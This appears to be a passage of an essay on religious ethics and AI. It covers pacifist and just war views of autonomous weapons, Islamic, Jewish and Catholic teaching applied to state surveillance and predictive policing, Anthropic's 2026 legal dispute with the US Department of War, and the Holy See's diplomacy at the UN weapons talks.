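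An Anabaptist confession drawn up at Schleitheim, Switzerland, in 1527 helps explain how pacifists can make demands of governments. It says that God ordained the sword for rulers "outside the perfection of Christ", to punish the wicked and protect the good, but that Christians may not wield it. Someone who holds this view expects rulers to use force and can ask them to use less. A Mennonite could therefore support a treaty against autonomous weapons without approving of the weapons it permits. But a rule requiring human control risks making the rest of war look respectable. Leo writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable", and a pacifist would say the same of a human operator.

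Ramsey's Samaritan is the standard challenge to this position. Pacifists reply that there are ways to protect people without killing, that wars to save the innocent usually kill a great many of them, and that Christians must obey Jesus even when obedience fails. The first two replies depend on the facts of each case. The third applies whatever the facts are, but it requires the victim to suffer the consequences of someone else's faithfulness.

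Winright borrows a distinction from the peace scholar David Cortright between absolute pacifism and a "pragmatic or conditional" kind, which opposes war in principle but accepts some force to defend the vulnerable. He thinks the conditional kind describes Leo and the present Catholic Church better than either absolute pacifism or just war theory. Francis came closer to absolute pacifism in his statements on the war in Ukraine. One of them, quoted in the publisher's summary of *The Catholic Case against War*, was that "wars are always unjust".

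### Human control without the theory

If the Church sets just war theory aside but keeps self-defence, someone must still decide when an attack justifies a response, who may order it, how much force is enough and whom the defenders may shoot. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* quotes the ethicist Ralph Potter, who wrote in 1969 that whenever people judge the use of force, including by police, "some analogue to the just war doctrine emerges". If he is right, people will still use the just war criteria under another name, and most arguments for human control will still apply.

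If all permissible force consisted of repelling attacks as they happen, the argument from legitimate authority would be the most vulnerable. Vitoria allows anyone to repel such an attack without a commission, so a critic could no longer object that a machine lacks a ruler's authority. But national defence is rarely limited to this kind of force. An army that destroys a supply depot eighty miles behind the front is carrying out a plan, and the Catechism leaves such decisions to those responsible for the common good.

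In his account of self-defence, Aquinas allows a private person to use necessary force against an attacker but not to intend the attacker's death. Only someone with public authority may intend to kill. Without a theory that grants this authority in war, it would be hard to justify any weapon built to kill people, including a rifle fired by a person.

The objection that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war is framed in terms of last resort but does not depend on it. Anyone who thinks wars are bad has a reason to oppose a weapon that causes more of them, and a pacifist can do so without separating just wars from unjust ones. The principle of distinction between combatants and civilians also has support outside just war theory, both in treaties and in the widely shared belief that it is wrong to kill the innocent.

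The arguments about moral judgment, proof, responsibility and dignity depend least on just war theory. Leo's claim that machines have no conscience is about what a judgment is, and it applies to a prison sentence as much as to an air strike. Jewish and Muslim jurists did not rely on Aquinas's three conditions when they worked out who is responsible for a death caused through an agent, a child or an animal.

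Even these arguments share an assumption with just war theory when people use them to demand human control of weapons. Saying that a person must make the decision to kill implies that a person may sometimes make it. If "outdated" meant that no killing in war could be right, the human operator would be as guilty as anyone who left the choice to a machine, and human control would be worth having only where it reduced deaths. A Quaker could support human control for that reason but would still refuse to be the operator.

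## State surveillance and automated suspicion

Governments use software to decide whom to watch, stop or lock up far more often than to decide whom to kill. The just war criteria barely apply to these uses, most of which occur in peacetime and involve a government's own people. Religious traditions have other rules for them, many of which began as rules about neighbours who could see into each other's yards or officials who listened at doors.

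### Spying, windows and letters

Verse 49:12 of the Qur'an tells believers to avoid much suspicion, because some of it is sinful, and forbids them to spy on one another. The Arabic term for this spying, *tajassus*, means prying into what people have kept hidden. A saying attributed to Muhammad warns that a ruler who looks for grounds to suspect his people corrupts them.

The best-known illustration is a story about Umar, the second caliph, who used to patrol Medina at night. He heard a man singing in a house, climbed the wall and found him with a woman and some wine. The man replied that he had committed one sin but Umar had committed three, because God had forbidden spying and had told people to enter houses by their doors and to ask permission before entering someone else's home. Umar let him off. In the story, the search is wrong even though the man is guilty. The story may be legendary,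 but al-Ghazali, one of the most influential Muslim theologians, repeated it as a lesson for people who police others' morals.

Jurists allowed exceptions, including spying on an enemy in war. Al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century judge in Baghdad, wrote that the *muhtasib*, the official who policed markets and public morals, could act on what he saw or heard from the street but could not go looking for hidden offences. If a trustworthy person told him that a man had taken someone aside to murder him, however, the *muhtasib* could spy and break in, because waiting would allow a wrong that nobody could put right. Al-Mawardi gave illicit sex as another example, though many modern readers would not consider it as serious as murder. His peacetime exception requires a credible report about particular people, which software does not have when it starts scanning everyone's messages for signs of a plot.

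Jewish law treats exposure to a neighbour's view as a kind of damage, *hezek re'iyah* ("damage by seeing"). The Mishnah forbids a householder to open a window opposite his neighbour's in a courtyard they share. The Talmud debates whether looking counts as damage, and later law follows the view that it does, so one owner can make the other share the cost of a wall. Nobody has to prove that the neighbour has looked, because the harm is having to live as though he might.

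Medieval Jews added a ban on reading other people's letters, which tradition attributes to Rabbi Gershom of Mainz, who lived around the year 1000. Anyone who broke it risked excommunication, and letter writers sometimes put a reminder of the ban on the outside of the letter. Merchants often had to trust their letters to travellers who could open them, so the ban is a fairly close precedent for rules on companies that carry other people's email.

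The Jewish rules bind neighbours and couriers, and the rabbis who made them did not have a modern police force in mind. The Islamic rule is easier to apply to governments because the man in the story quotes it to the head of state.

### Suspicion and the power of the state

In the third article of his question on judgment, Aquinas defines suspicion as thinking ill of someone on slight evidence, and he distinguishes three degrees of it. Starting to doubt someone's goodness is a minor sin that nobody entirely avoids. Being certain of someone's wickedness on slight evidence is a grave sin if the matter is grave, because it involves contempt for that person. A judge who condemns someone on suspicion commits a direct injustice.

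Aquinas also says that people suspect others because they are wicked themselves, because they dislike the person, or because, like the old, they have long experience of people doing wrong. He thinks experience makes suspicion less faulty because it brings a person closer to certainty. Defenders of predictive policing can use this point, since software has no grudges and can draw on millions of cases. But police databases mostly record whom officers chose to stop and arrest. If those officers acted from dislike, a system trained on their records will reproduce the effects of that dislike while appearing to rely only on experience.

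In the next article, Aquinas says it is better to be wrong often by thinking well of bad people than to be wrong less often by thinking ill of good ones, because only the second mistake injures anyone. He adds that someone who needs to guard against an evil may assume the worst without passing judgment on anyone. A family that locks its door, for example, is not accusing its neighbours. An airport that screens every passenger does much the same, but officers who pull one man aside as a probable terrorist have judged him.

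Christians who defend strong policing usually cite Romans 13, where Paul calls the ruler God's servant, who "does not bear the sword in vain" and punishes wrongdoers. In June 2018, the US attorney general, Jeff Sessions, cited the chapter to defend prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, a policy that separated thousands of children from their parents. Paul gives rulers authority to investigate crime. But he also writes that people who do right have no reason to fear them, and a state that watches everybody gives innocent people some reason to be careful.

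Subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social teaching, also limits that authority. Pius XI wrote in 1931 that it is unjust for a larger body to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. Parents, congregations and local police often notice trouble early, partly because people trust them enough to talk to them. A national system that monitors everyone takes over part of their work and may damage that trust. The principle doesn't forbid national surveillance, because larger bodies have a duty to help where smaller ones cannot cope, as in tracing an international bomb plot.

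### What the Vatican asks of governments

Leo XIV addresses surveillance in paragraph 171 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. ICLRS's *From Dignitatis Humanae to Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a commentary from a law and religion research centre, relates the paragraph to the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom. Whoever collects data on a large scale can profile people and predict and steer their behaviour, often without their full awareness. This control can work without prohibitions, because people who know that a system can reward or penalise them, or make their views harder to find, may start to conform and censor themselves.

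There is some evidence that surveillance leads people to censor themselves. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Most readers of these articles were presumably just curious. Other causes may have contributed to the drop, and reading fewer articles is a mild form of self-censorship, but people changed what they read even though nobody had threatened them.

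The encyclical calls for clear regulations, transparency, effective remedies and proportionate limits on invasive technology. In practice, the public should be able to read the rules, anyone wrongly flagged by a system should be able to find out and have the mistake corrected, and the intrusion should be no greater than the danger justifies. This is much less strict than Leo's position on killing, since a police force that used facial recognition under a published law with a working appeals process could satisfy him.

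The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* argues that privacy protects conscience and the freedom to form relationships, and that AI can now infer how people think from very little data. It calls surveillance unjustifiable when the aim is to exploit people, restrict their freedom or benefit a few at the expense of the many. It also rejects "social scoring", partly on the grounds that no one should lose the chance to change because of their past.

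The note judges surveillance largely by its purpose, while the encyclical's demands concern how a government carries it out. A ministry that sincerely wants to prevent murders would easily meet the note's standard but could still fail the encyclical's by keeping its rules secret. The note also warns that governments can use surveillance to control believers. Human Rights Watch found that a police system in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghur Muslims live, singled out people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

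### Data that nobody has used

Intelligence agencies sometimes argue that storing records harms nobody until an analyst opens them. Aquinas gives this argument some support, because he holds that the wrong of suspicion lies in judging someone, and a stored file contains no judgment until somebody makes one. In Jewish law the harm comes earlier, because a window overlooking a neighbour's home can harm the neighbour before anyone looks through it. The Qur'an forbids spying itself, regardless of what the spy finds or does with it.

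Data from public places is a harder case. The Mishnah allows windows that face a public street, where passers-by can see in anyway. But the Talmud requires the owners of two houses on opposite sides of a street to each screen half of his roof from the other. In its discussion, one owner objects that the public can already see his neighbour. The neighbour replies that the public sees him by day but not at night, and when he stands but not when he sits, while the man across the street sees him all the time. Cameras and location data raise the same problem. One sighting of a car reveals little, but a year of sightings can show where its owner worships, sleeps and sees a doctor.

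Collecting data can be wrong before anyone acts on it, at least when the collection is continuous and covers people whom nobody has reason to suspect. The wrong is more serious when officials can look at the data easily. Footage that police delete after a day unless someone reports a crime exposes people much less than a permanent archive that police can search by face. A different government may also gain access to the data. Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons, and after 1940 the German occupiers used them to find Jews.

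### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US government concerned both surveillance and weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of War asked the company to remove every restriction on the military's use of Claude and to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

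Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also believed that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. His warning is close to the Talmud's point about the roof.

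The company's objections were narrower than the religious ones. Amodei wrote about what "today's technology" can safely do, so a more reliable model might satisfy him on weapons but would not satisfy Leo. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and the company's terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. Catholic teaching on dignity gives no reason to think foreigners have a weaker claim to privacy, although a government owes its own citizens special care. The limits were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

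The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

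Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are highly vulnerable to manipulation, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that its terms would restrict the department more than the law requires. He also wrote that the company had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that its leaders had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He added that the company had grown more hostile in the press and that its leaders had questioned a permitted use of its technology during active operations.

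AFPI, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the appeals court in Washington. It argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier who can withhold or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The argument is serious even if Anthropic did nothing wrong, because an army that has planned around a tool cannot easily replace it halfway through a campaign.

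Fourteen Catholic scholars of moral theology, philosophy and social thought supported Anthropic in a brief on 13 March. They said the company had acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen", according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. The scholars opposed mass surveillance on grounds of privacy and subsidiarity. They argued that autonomous weapons "problematically obscure human agency" and shift responsibility from people to machines, in a passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown*. They described the company's limits as "caution, not defiance".

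Their argument about weapons would justify a permanent refusal, which is more than Anthropic had asked for. Subsidiarity supports the company only in part. A business is one of the smaller bodies the principle protects, so a government needs a strong reason to force it to supply a product or to cut it off from unrelated customers. Defence, however, is properly the state's task, so a company may refuse an army's order, but it may not fill the order and then choose the army's battles. Anthropic's supporters can reply that it had set its two limits in advance, had never objected to a particular operation, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. But if Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the company had also proposed to decide exceptions case by case, which is closer to choosing the battles.

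The courts have disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it due process. She also relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. She noted that the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

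On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a separate challenge under a different procurement law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Rao, who later joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach".

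On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The government's appeal against the March injunction in California was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Neither lawsuit requires a court to decide whether mass surveillance or autonomous killing is wrong.

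### Chicago's list

Chicago's police scored people to prevent shootings, and the idea had a sound basis. The sociologist Andrew Papachristos and his colleagues found that about 70% of the city's non-fatal gunshot injuries over several years occurred within networks that contained less than 6% of its population. The police began with a short list in 2013. Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people, with scores of up to 500 based on factors such as age, arrests and whether they had been shot before. Officers visited some people with high scores, offered them help and warned them about the penalties for further crimes.

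Researchers at the RAND Corporation studied the first version, which listed 426 people. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects. In January 2020, two months after the police dropped the scores, the city's inspector general criticised them as unreliable and objected that they could count against people whose arrests had never led to a conviction.

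Robert McDaniel, a young man with no record of violence, was one of the people police visited in 2013. He told *The Verge*, a technology news site, that the attention made his neighbours suspect he was an informer. He was later shot twice, and he blamed the list.

Aquinas's distinction between a remedy and a judgment fits this system well. A social worker who offers a high-scoring man a job assumes the worst for the sake of safety without condemning him, while a detective who treats the same score as a reason to arrest him is judging him on suspicion. Chicago's police used the score for both purposes, and the men they visited could not tell which one had prompted the visit. Al-Mawardi would have wanted a credible report that a particular person was about to kill, which a high score does not provide, even if the scores are accurate on average.

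The list also fell short of paragraph 171, because people on it had no reliable way to learn their score or challenge it. Subsidiarity points to an alternative Chicago already had in its outreach workers, many of them former gang members, who heard about feuds early and tried to talk people out of revenge. Studies of such programmes have had mixed results, but the workers knew why people were quarrelling and had no power to arrest them. A list visible only to these workers and used only to offer help would have avoided most of the objections.

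### Coercion that someone can undo

Leo's rule forbids entrusting lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines. Taken literally, it would allow a machine to stop a traveller, freeze a welfare payment or hold a suspect overnight, because an official can release or repay the person later.

Much of this coercion is harder to undo than it seems. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to footage of a shop theft. They held him for about thirty hours. Prosecutors dropped the case, but his young daughters had already seen the arrest. Officers made the formal decision to arrest him, but a machine deciding alone could do the same damage. If a machine deported a refugee, the refugee might be dead before an appeal succeeded. Long detention and deportation into danger therefore come under Leo's rule.

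Aquinas's objection to suspicion sets a better limit on coercion by machines than a stricter reading that would bar it entirely, on the ground that every penalty calls for moral judgment. The stricter reading would rule out speed cameras that issue fines automatically, which few believers consider sinful. A speed camera measures what the driver did, the fine is small and the driver can contest it. Aquinas's objection concerns the evidence for a penalty, whether or not anyone can reverse it. A system that jailed people for a weekend because they resembled past offenders would violate his rule even if it compensated them afterwards.

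Whether a decision can be reversed also depends on institutions. An overnight detention can be undone only if someone with the power to end it listens to the detainee in time. If no such person exists, a decision that is temporary on paper may be irreversible for the person it affects, and a machine should not make it.

### Surveillance that prevents killing

Religious opponents of surveillance also have to consider the people it might save. Leviticus 19:16 forbids both going about as a talebearer and standing idly by while a neighbour's blood is shed. Maimonides applies the second prohibition to anyone who hears of a plot against another person and fails to warn him. Saving a life overrides nearly every commandment in Jewish law, including the ban on reading other people's letters. Al-Mawardi let officials break into a house to save a life.

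Watching known suspects has prevented killings. In 2006, British investigators secretly filmed men in a London flat making bombs out of soft-drink bottles. The men planned to set them off on airliners over the Atlantic, but police arrested them first. All the traditions discussed here could accept that operation, because the investigators already had good reason to suspect these men and the danger was enormous.

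The evidence on bulk collection, which gathers data about people nobody suspects, is less clear. A US government oversight board reported in 2014 that it could not find one case in which the bulk collection of domestic phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But David Anderson, a British lawyer who examined secret files for a 2016 review of Britain's bulk powers, concluded that most of the powers had proved useful, including against terrorist plots. The two reviews looked at different programmes, so both may be right.

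AI makes bulk collection more useful and more dangerous. A model that can read every message might find a plot that no informant has reported, a case al-Mawardi's exception doesn't cover. But the labor needed to read messages used to protect ordinary people. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 full-time staff, and many more informers, to watch a population of 16 million. A government with capable models could watch people more closely with far fewer staff, so fewer staff would be in a position to object.

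Most of these traditions treat watching someone as a lesser wrong than killing an innocent person, and they allow exceptions to save life. A believer can therefore weigh lives saved against privacy lost, though Leo does not allow such weighing for lethal decisions. The believer also has to consider whether a narrower search would have saved the same people. A government that keeps the evidence secret can still let an independent reviewer read the files, as Britain did with Anderson. If it refuses, its citizens have little reason to accept that the programme saves lives.

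## The Holy See and other religious bodies at the UN weapons talks

The Holy See makes its case against autonomous weapons to believers and also to governments, mostly at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. The convention dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause needless suffering. Each of its five protocols covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that join it. The Holy See is a non-voting observer in the UN General Assembly but a full party to the CCW, where its diplomats have the same standing as those of the other 127 parties. Any party can block a decision.

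### Ten years of statements

Governments held their first CCW meeting on these weapons in May 2014. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who then represented the Holy See in Geneva, argued that even a well-programmed machine that complied with the law of war could not replace people in decisions over life and death. He said such decisions call for compassion and insight, which nobody can program, even though soldiers often lack these qualities in battle. He wanted "meaningful human intervention" in every such decision. By the end of the meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted five states in favour of a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See.

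The April 2015 paper *The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Ethical Questions* set out the moral reasons behind Tomasi's answer. It also argued against using any weapon whose behaviour people cannot fully control, an objection that does not depend on any view about compassion. A year later, *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* added legal and security reasons to the moral ones. A government could accept many of these reasons without sharing the Holy See's theology.

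In November 2018 the Holy See's Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, told the parties that they had an "imperative duty to act promptly" to prevent an arms race and greater inequality and instability, according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). He asked them to prohibit the weapons before they became part of ordinary warfare. The convention's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers was a precedent, because states agreed to it before any army had used the lasers in battle. That opportunity has largely passed for autonomous weapons, since drones and AI-assisted weapons are now common in Ukraine and the Middle East. A ban would require some armies to give up weapons they already rely on.

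In 2021 the Holy See proposed an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence to supervise the development of such systems. The proposal appeared in its working paper for that year's Review Conference, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, which was about translating ethical concerns into rules. The nearest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors count and seal nuclear material. Weapons software would be harder to inspect, because a drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and an update can turn the first into the second overnight.

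At the same conference, Monsignor John Putzer called for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" of weapons. He reasoned that only humans can see the results of their actions and connect cause with effect, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021). This argument has become less convincing, and will get weaker still, because current AI models trace causes and effects well enough to find faults in complicated software that experts had missed. Tomasi's argument about compassion holds up better, because machines' competence alone would not refute it.

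In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies. He asked the leaders to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban their use. The argument was familiar by then, but he was now making it in person to leaders whose governments build and buy such weapons. In their communiqué, the leaders recognised the need for a framework on responsible military AI but did not adopt his ban.

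Two months later, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero called for a moratorium that would last while governments negotiated. Even Arkin supported a moratorium, which is easier for a sceptic to accept than a ban.

The Holy See also began to back proposals that covered less than its own. In one statement to a UN meeting in New York in late 2024, it supported the secretary-general's call for a treaty by 2026 against autonomous weapons "that function without human control or oversight". In another, it said it "strongly welcomes" the recommendation. Jurkovič had wanted to prohibit the whole category, but the secretary-general's wording could allow a weapon that picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it.

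### The appeals of 2026

The Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, and warned that humanity had reached "a critical juncture". Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) notes that the United States was by then moving quickly to build up military AI, including autonomous weapons.

Leo XIV spoke on 30 October, a little over two weeks before the Seventh Review Conference. He urged the states meeting in Geneva to move towards a ban and said that AI must be "disarmed". He also said that people must be ready to reject some uses of AI, and that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose effects nobody can foresee or control (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force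 must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight".

Leo's mention of freedom extends the appeal to policing and detention. But "oversight" is weaker than the encyclical's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to machines and, like the secretary-general's wording, could permit supervised weapons. Leo probably did not intend to soften his position, but a government that wanted to keep such weapons could quote the October sentence in its favour.

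The Holy See's latest paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, is dated 19 November 2026, the fourth day of the conference. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the Holy See wants "a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS", including "a clear and specific prohibition" on systems that "target human beings" and on systems "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) adds that the paper calls for a legally binding agreement, with the moratorium to apply in the meantime.

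The first prohibition is fairly clear. It covers a munition that searches a district for armed men, but not a naval gun that shoots down missiles. The second is harder to apply. A weapon that targets radars may kill their crews, and because its user foresees those deaths, it would be odd to call them accidental. But if "accidental" means "unintended", the prohibition covers almost any autonomous weapon that an army uses near people. It would then be stricter than both the doctrine of double effect and the law of war, which permits incidental civilian deaths that are not excessive.

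The paper contains a possible justification for this double standard. According to the summary in InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), it holds that proportionality and distinction require human virtues that nothing can replace. If only a person can weigh civilian deaths against a military aim, then an attack in which nobody does so should not cause such deaths. An artillery officer can do this weighing before firing. But whoever launches an autonomous weapon may also have weighed the expected deaths beforehand, and the prohibition as worded would apply to that person too.

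Much of the rest of the paper restates the encyclical's argument about moral judgment in diplomatic language. The paper also says that AI makes war faster and more impersonal, "reducing victims to data". Two of its points rely little on theology. One is that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a rapid escalation. The other is that peacekeeping and rebuilding after a war depend on how the two sides fought it.

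The paper argues from humanitarian law and human dignity and does not address the dispute over just war theory. That same week, Cardinal Michael Czerny told an audience in Sofia that the pope considers the theory superseded, according to InfoVaticana. Leaving that view out of the Geneva paper made sense because the delegates were discussing how armies may fight, and calling the theory outdated would have invited them to ask whether the Holy See thought any of their weapons legitimate.

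### The public conscience

Balestrero also made a legal argument in the Holy See's August 2024 statement, describing growing public concern about these weapons as a "conscience publique" that governments cannot ignore. The French phrase comes from the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Delegates could not agree whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters, so Martens proposed a sentence for the preamble to cover whatever the conference left unsettled. Under the clause, where no treaty applies, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of the public conscience". Later treaties repeat the clause, including the CCW in its preamble.

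Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On the narrowest reading, it only restates that customary law still applies where treaties have gaps. On a middle reading, it means that unclear rules should be interpreted humanely. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon could be illegal because people find it abhorrent. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said the clause had been an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not conclude that public abhorrence made those weapons illegal in all circumstances.

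The Italian legal scholar Diego Mauri argued in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020) that the Holy See is well placed to invoke the clause. The idea is plausible because the Holy See speaks to believers in nearly every country. It also has no army to equip or arms industry to protect, so it can make a moral argument in a disarmament meeting without anyone suspecting it of seeking an advantage over a rival.

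The weakness lies in the Catholic Church's own understanding of conscience as a judgment that can be mistaken and that each person has a duty to inform. The Church has never let majorities settle moral questions such as abortion. If "public conscience" means what most people think, the Holy See can report it but has no special authority over it. If it means what people would think after careful reflection, the Holy See still has to persuade governments that people would reach its conclusion. Balestrero's evidence was an intergovernmental conference in Vienna in April 2024 and others like it, which show what concerned diplomats and campaigners think.

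The polling company Ipsos has surveyed opinion on autonomous weapons several times for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In late 2020 it polled adults in 28 countries, and about six in ten opposed the use of such weapons in war, while about one in five supported it. About two thirds of the opponents chose as a reason that machines should not be allowed to kill. India was the clearest exception to the general opposition, but majorities were opposed in China, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, all of which were developing weapons with less and less human control.

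These figures predate the full-scale war in Ukraine, and a campaign with a position on the issue paid for them. Experiments also suggest that opposition depends partly on how researchers ask the question. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became considerably more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. In a more recent experiment with Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that attitudes shifted significantly with beliefs about whether autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. They found only limited evidence that concern about dignity drove opposition.

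That last result is awkward for the Holy See. Its case rests on dignity and judgment, which it thinks better engineering cannot supply, whereas many of the people whose conscience it invokes seem to be worried about errors. If machines became visibly more accurate than soldiers, public opposition might fall, but the Holy See's argument would not change. The polls support a moratorium today but are much weaker evidence for a permanent prohibition.

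### Other religious bodies

The World Council of Churches (WCC), a fellowship of more than 350 Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, asked for a ban before the Holy See did. At its assembly in Busan, South Korea, in November 2013, six months before Tomasi spoke, it recommended that governments support a pre-emptive ban on drones and other robotic weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention. It later gave its members a campaign guide on the subject. A WCC statement does not commit every member church. The Russian Orthodox Church belongs to the council, and its patriarch supports Russia's war in Ukraine.

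In 2014 the Dutch organisation PAX and the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International collected signatures for an interfaith declaration calling for a global ban. More than 160 religious leaders and organisations eventually signed. The declaration calls robotic warfare "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life", which is Tomasi's position in language that members of most religions could accept. The signatures show that this view is widespread among religious leaders interested in disarmament, but they don't commit anyone else in those religions to it.

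Pax Christi International also belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By late 2021 the coalition had about 180 member organisations in 68 countries, according to Catholic Review. Jonathan Frerichs, Pax Christi's representative, told Catholic Review that many groups and governments agreed that no one may hand life-and-death decisions to a machine. He said "the Holy See has said it as well as anybody."

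Soka Gakkai International, a lay Buddhist movement that began in Japan, is the most active Buddhist body on the issue. It joined the campaign in 2018, and its president, Daisaku Ikeda, called in 2019 for negotiations on a treaty to prohibit the weapons. Its staff have warned UN bodies that some software recognises certain racial groups less accurately than others, and that using it in weapons would carry this bias into targeting. Diplomats can test this claim, which makes it useful to them, but better training data could partly reduce the bias. The claim also has little to do with the early Buddhist teaching that makes the operator's own intention the gravest part of a killing.

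Other traditions have said much less in Geneva. No international council of Muslim jurists appears to have ruled specifically on autonomous weapons, although Muslim scholars have written about them and Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013. Israel's Chief Rabbinate does not seem to have taken a position either. The nearest Jewish equivalent is the responsum by Nevins, which is meant for Jews with questions about halakha. Orthodox churches have spoken mainly through the WCC. Hindu organisations have been almost entirely absent from the debate.

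Some of these groups have signed a broader Catholic initiative, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined it in 2023, and leaders from several Asian religions followed in Hiroshima in July 2024. The Rome Call covers principles such as transparency and accountability but does not address weapons. Francis repeated his appeal for a ban on autonomous weapons in his message to the Hiroshima meeting, but those who signed the Rome Call there did not endorse that appeal by signing. Their signatures are therefore not evidence that the world's religions agree about autonomous weapons.

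### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for a treaty was broad before the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already asked for talks on a new protocol. They wanted a draft within a year, Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, then proposed a slower timetable, which Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

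On 29 October a General Assembly committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. A state could vote for this resolution without wanting rules that bind it. During the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

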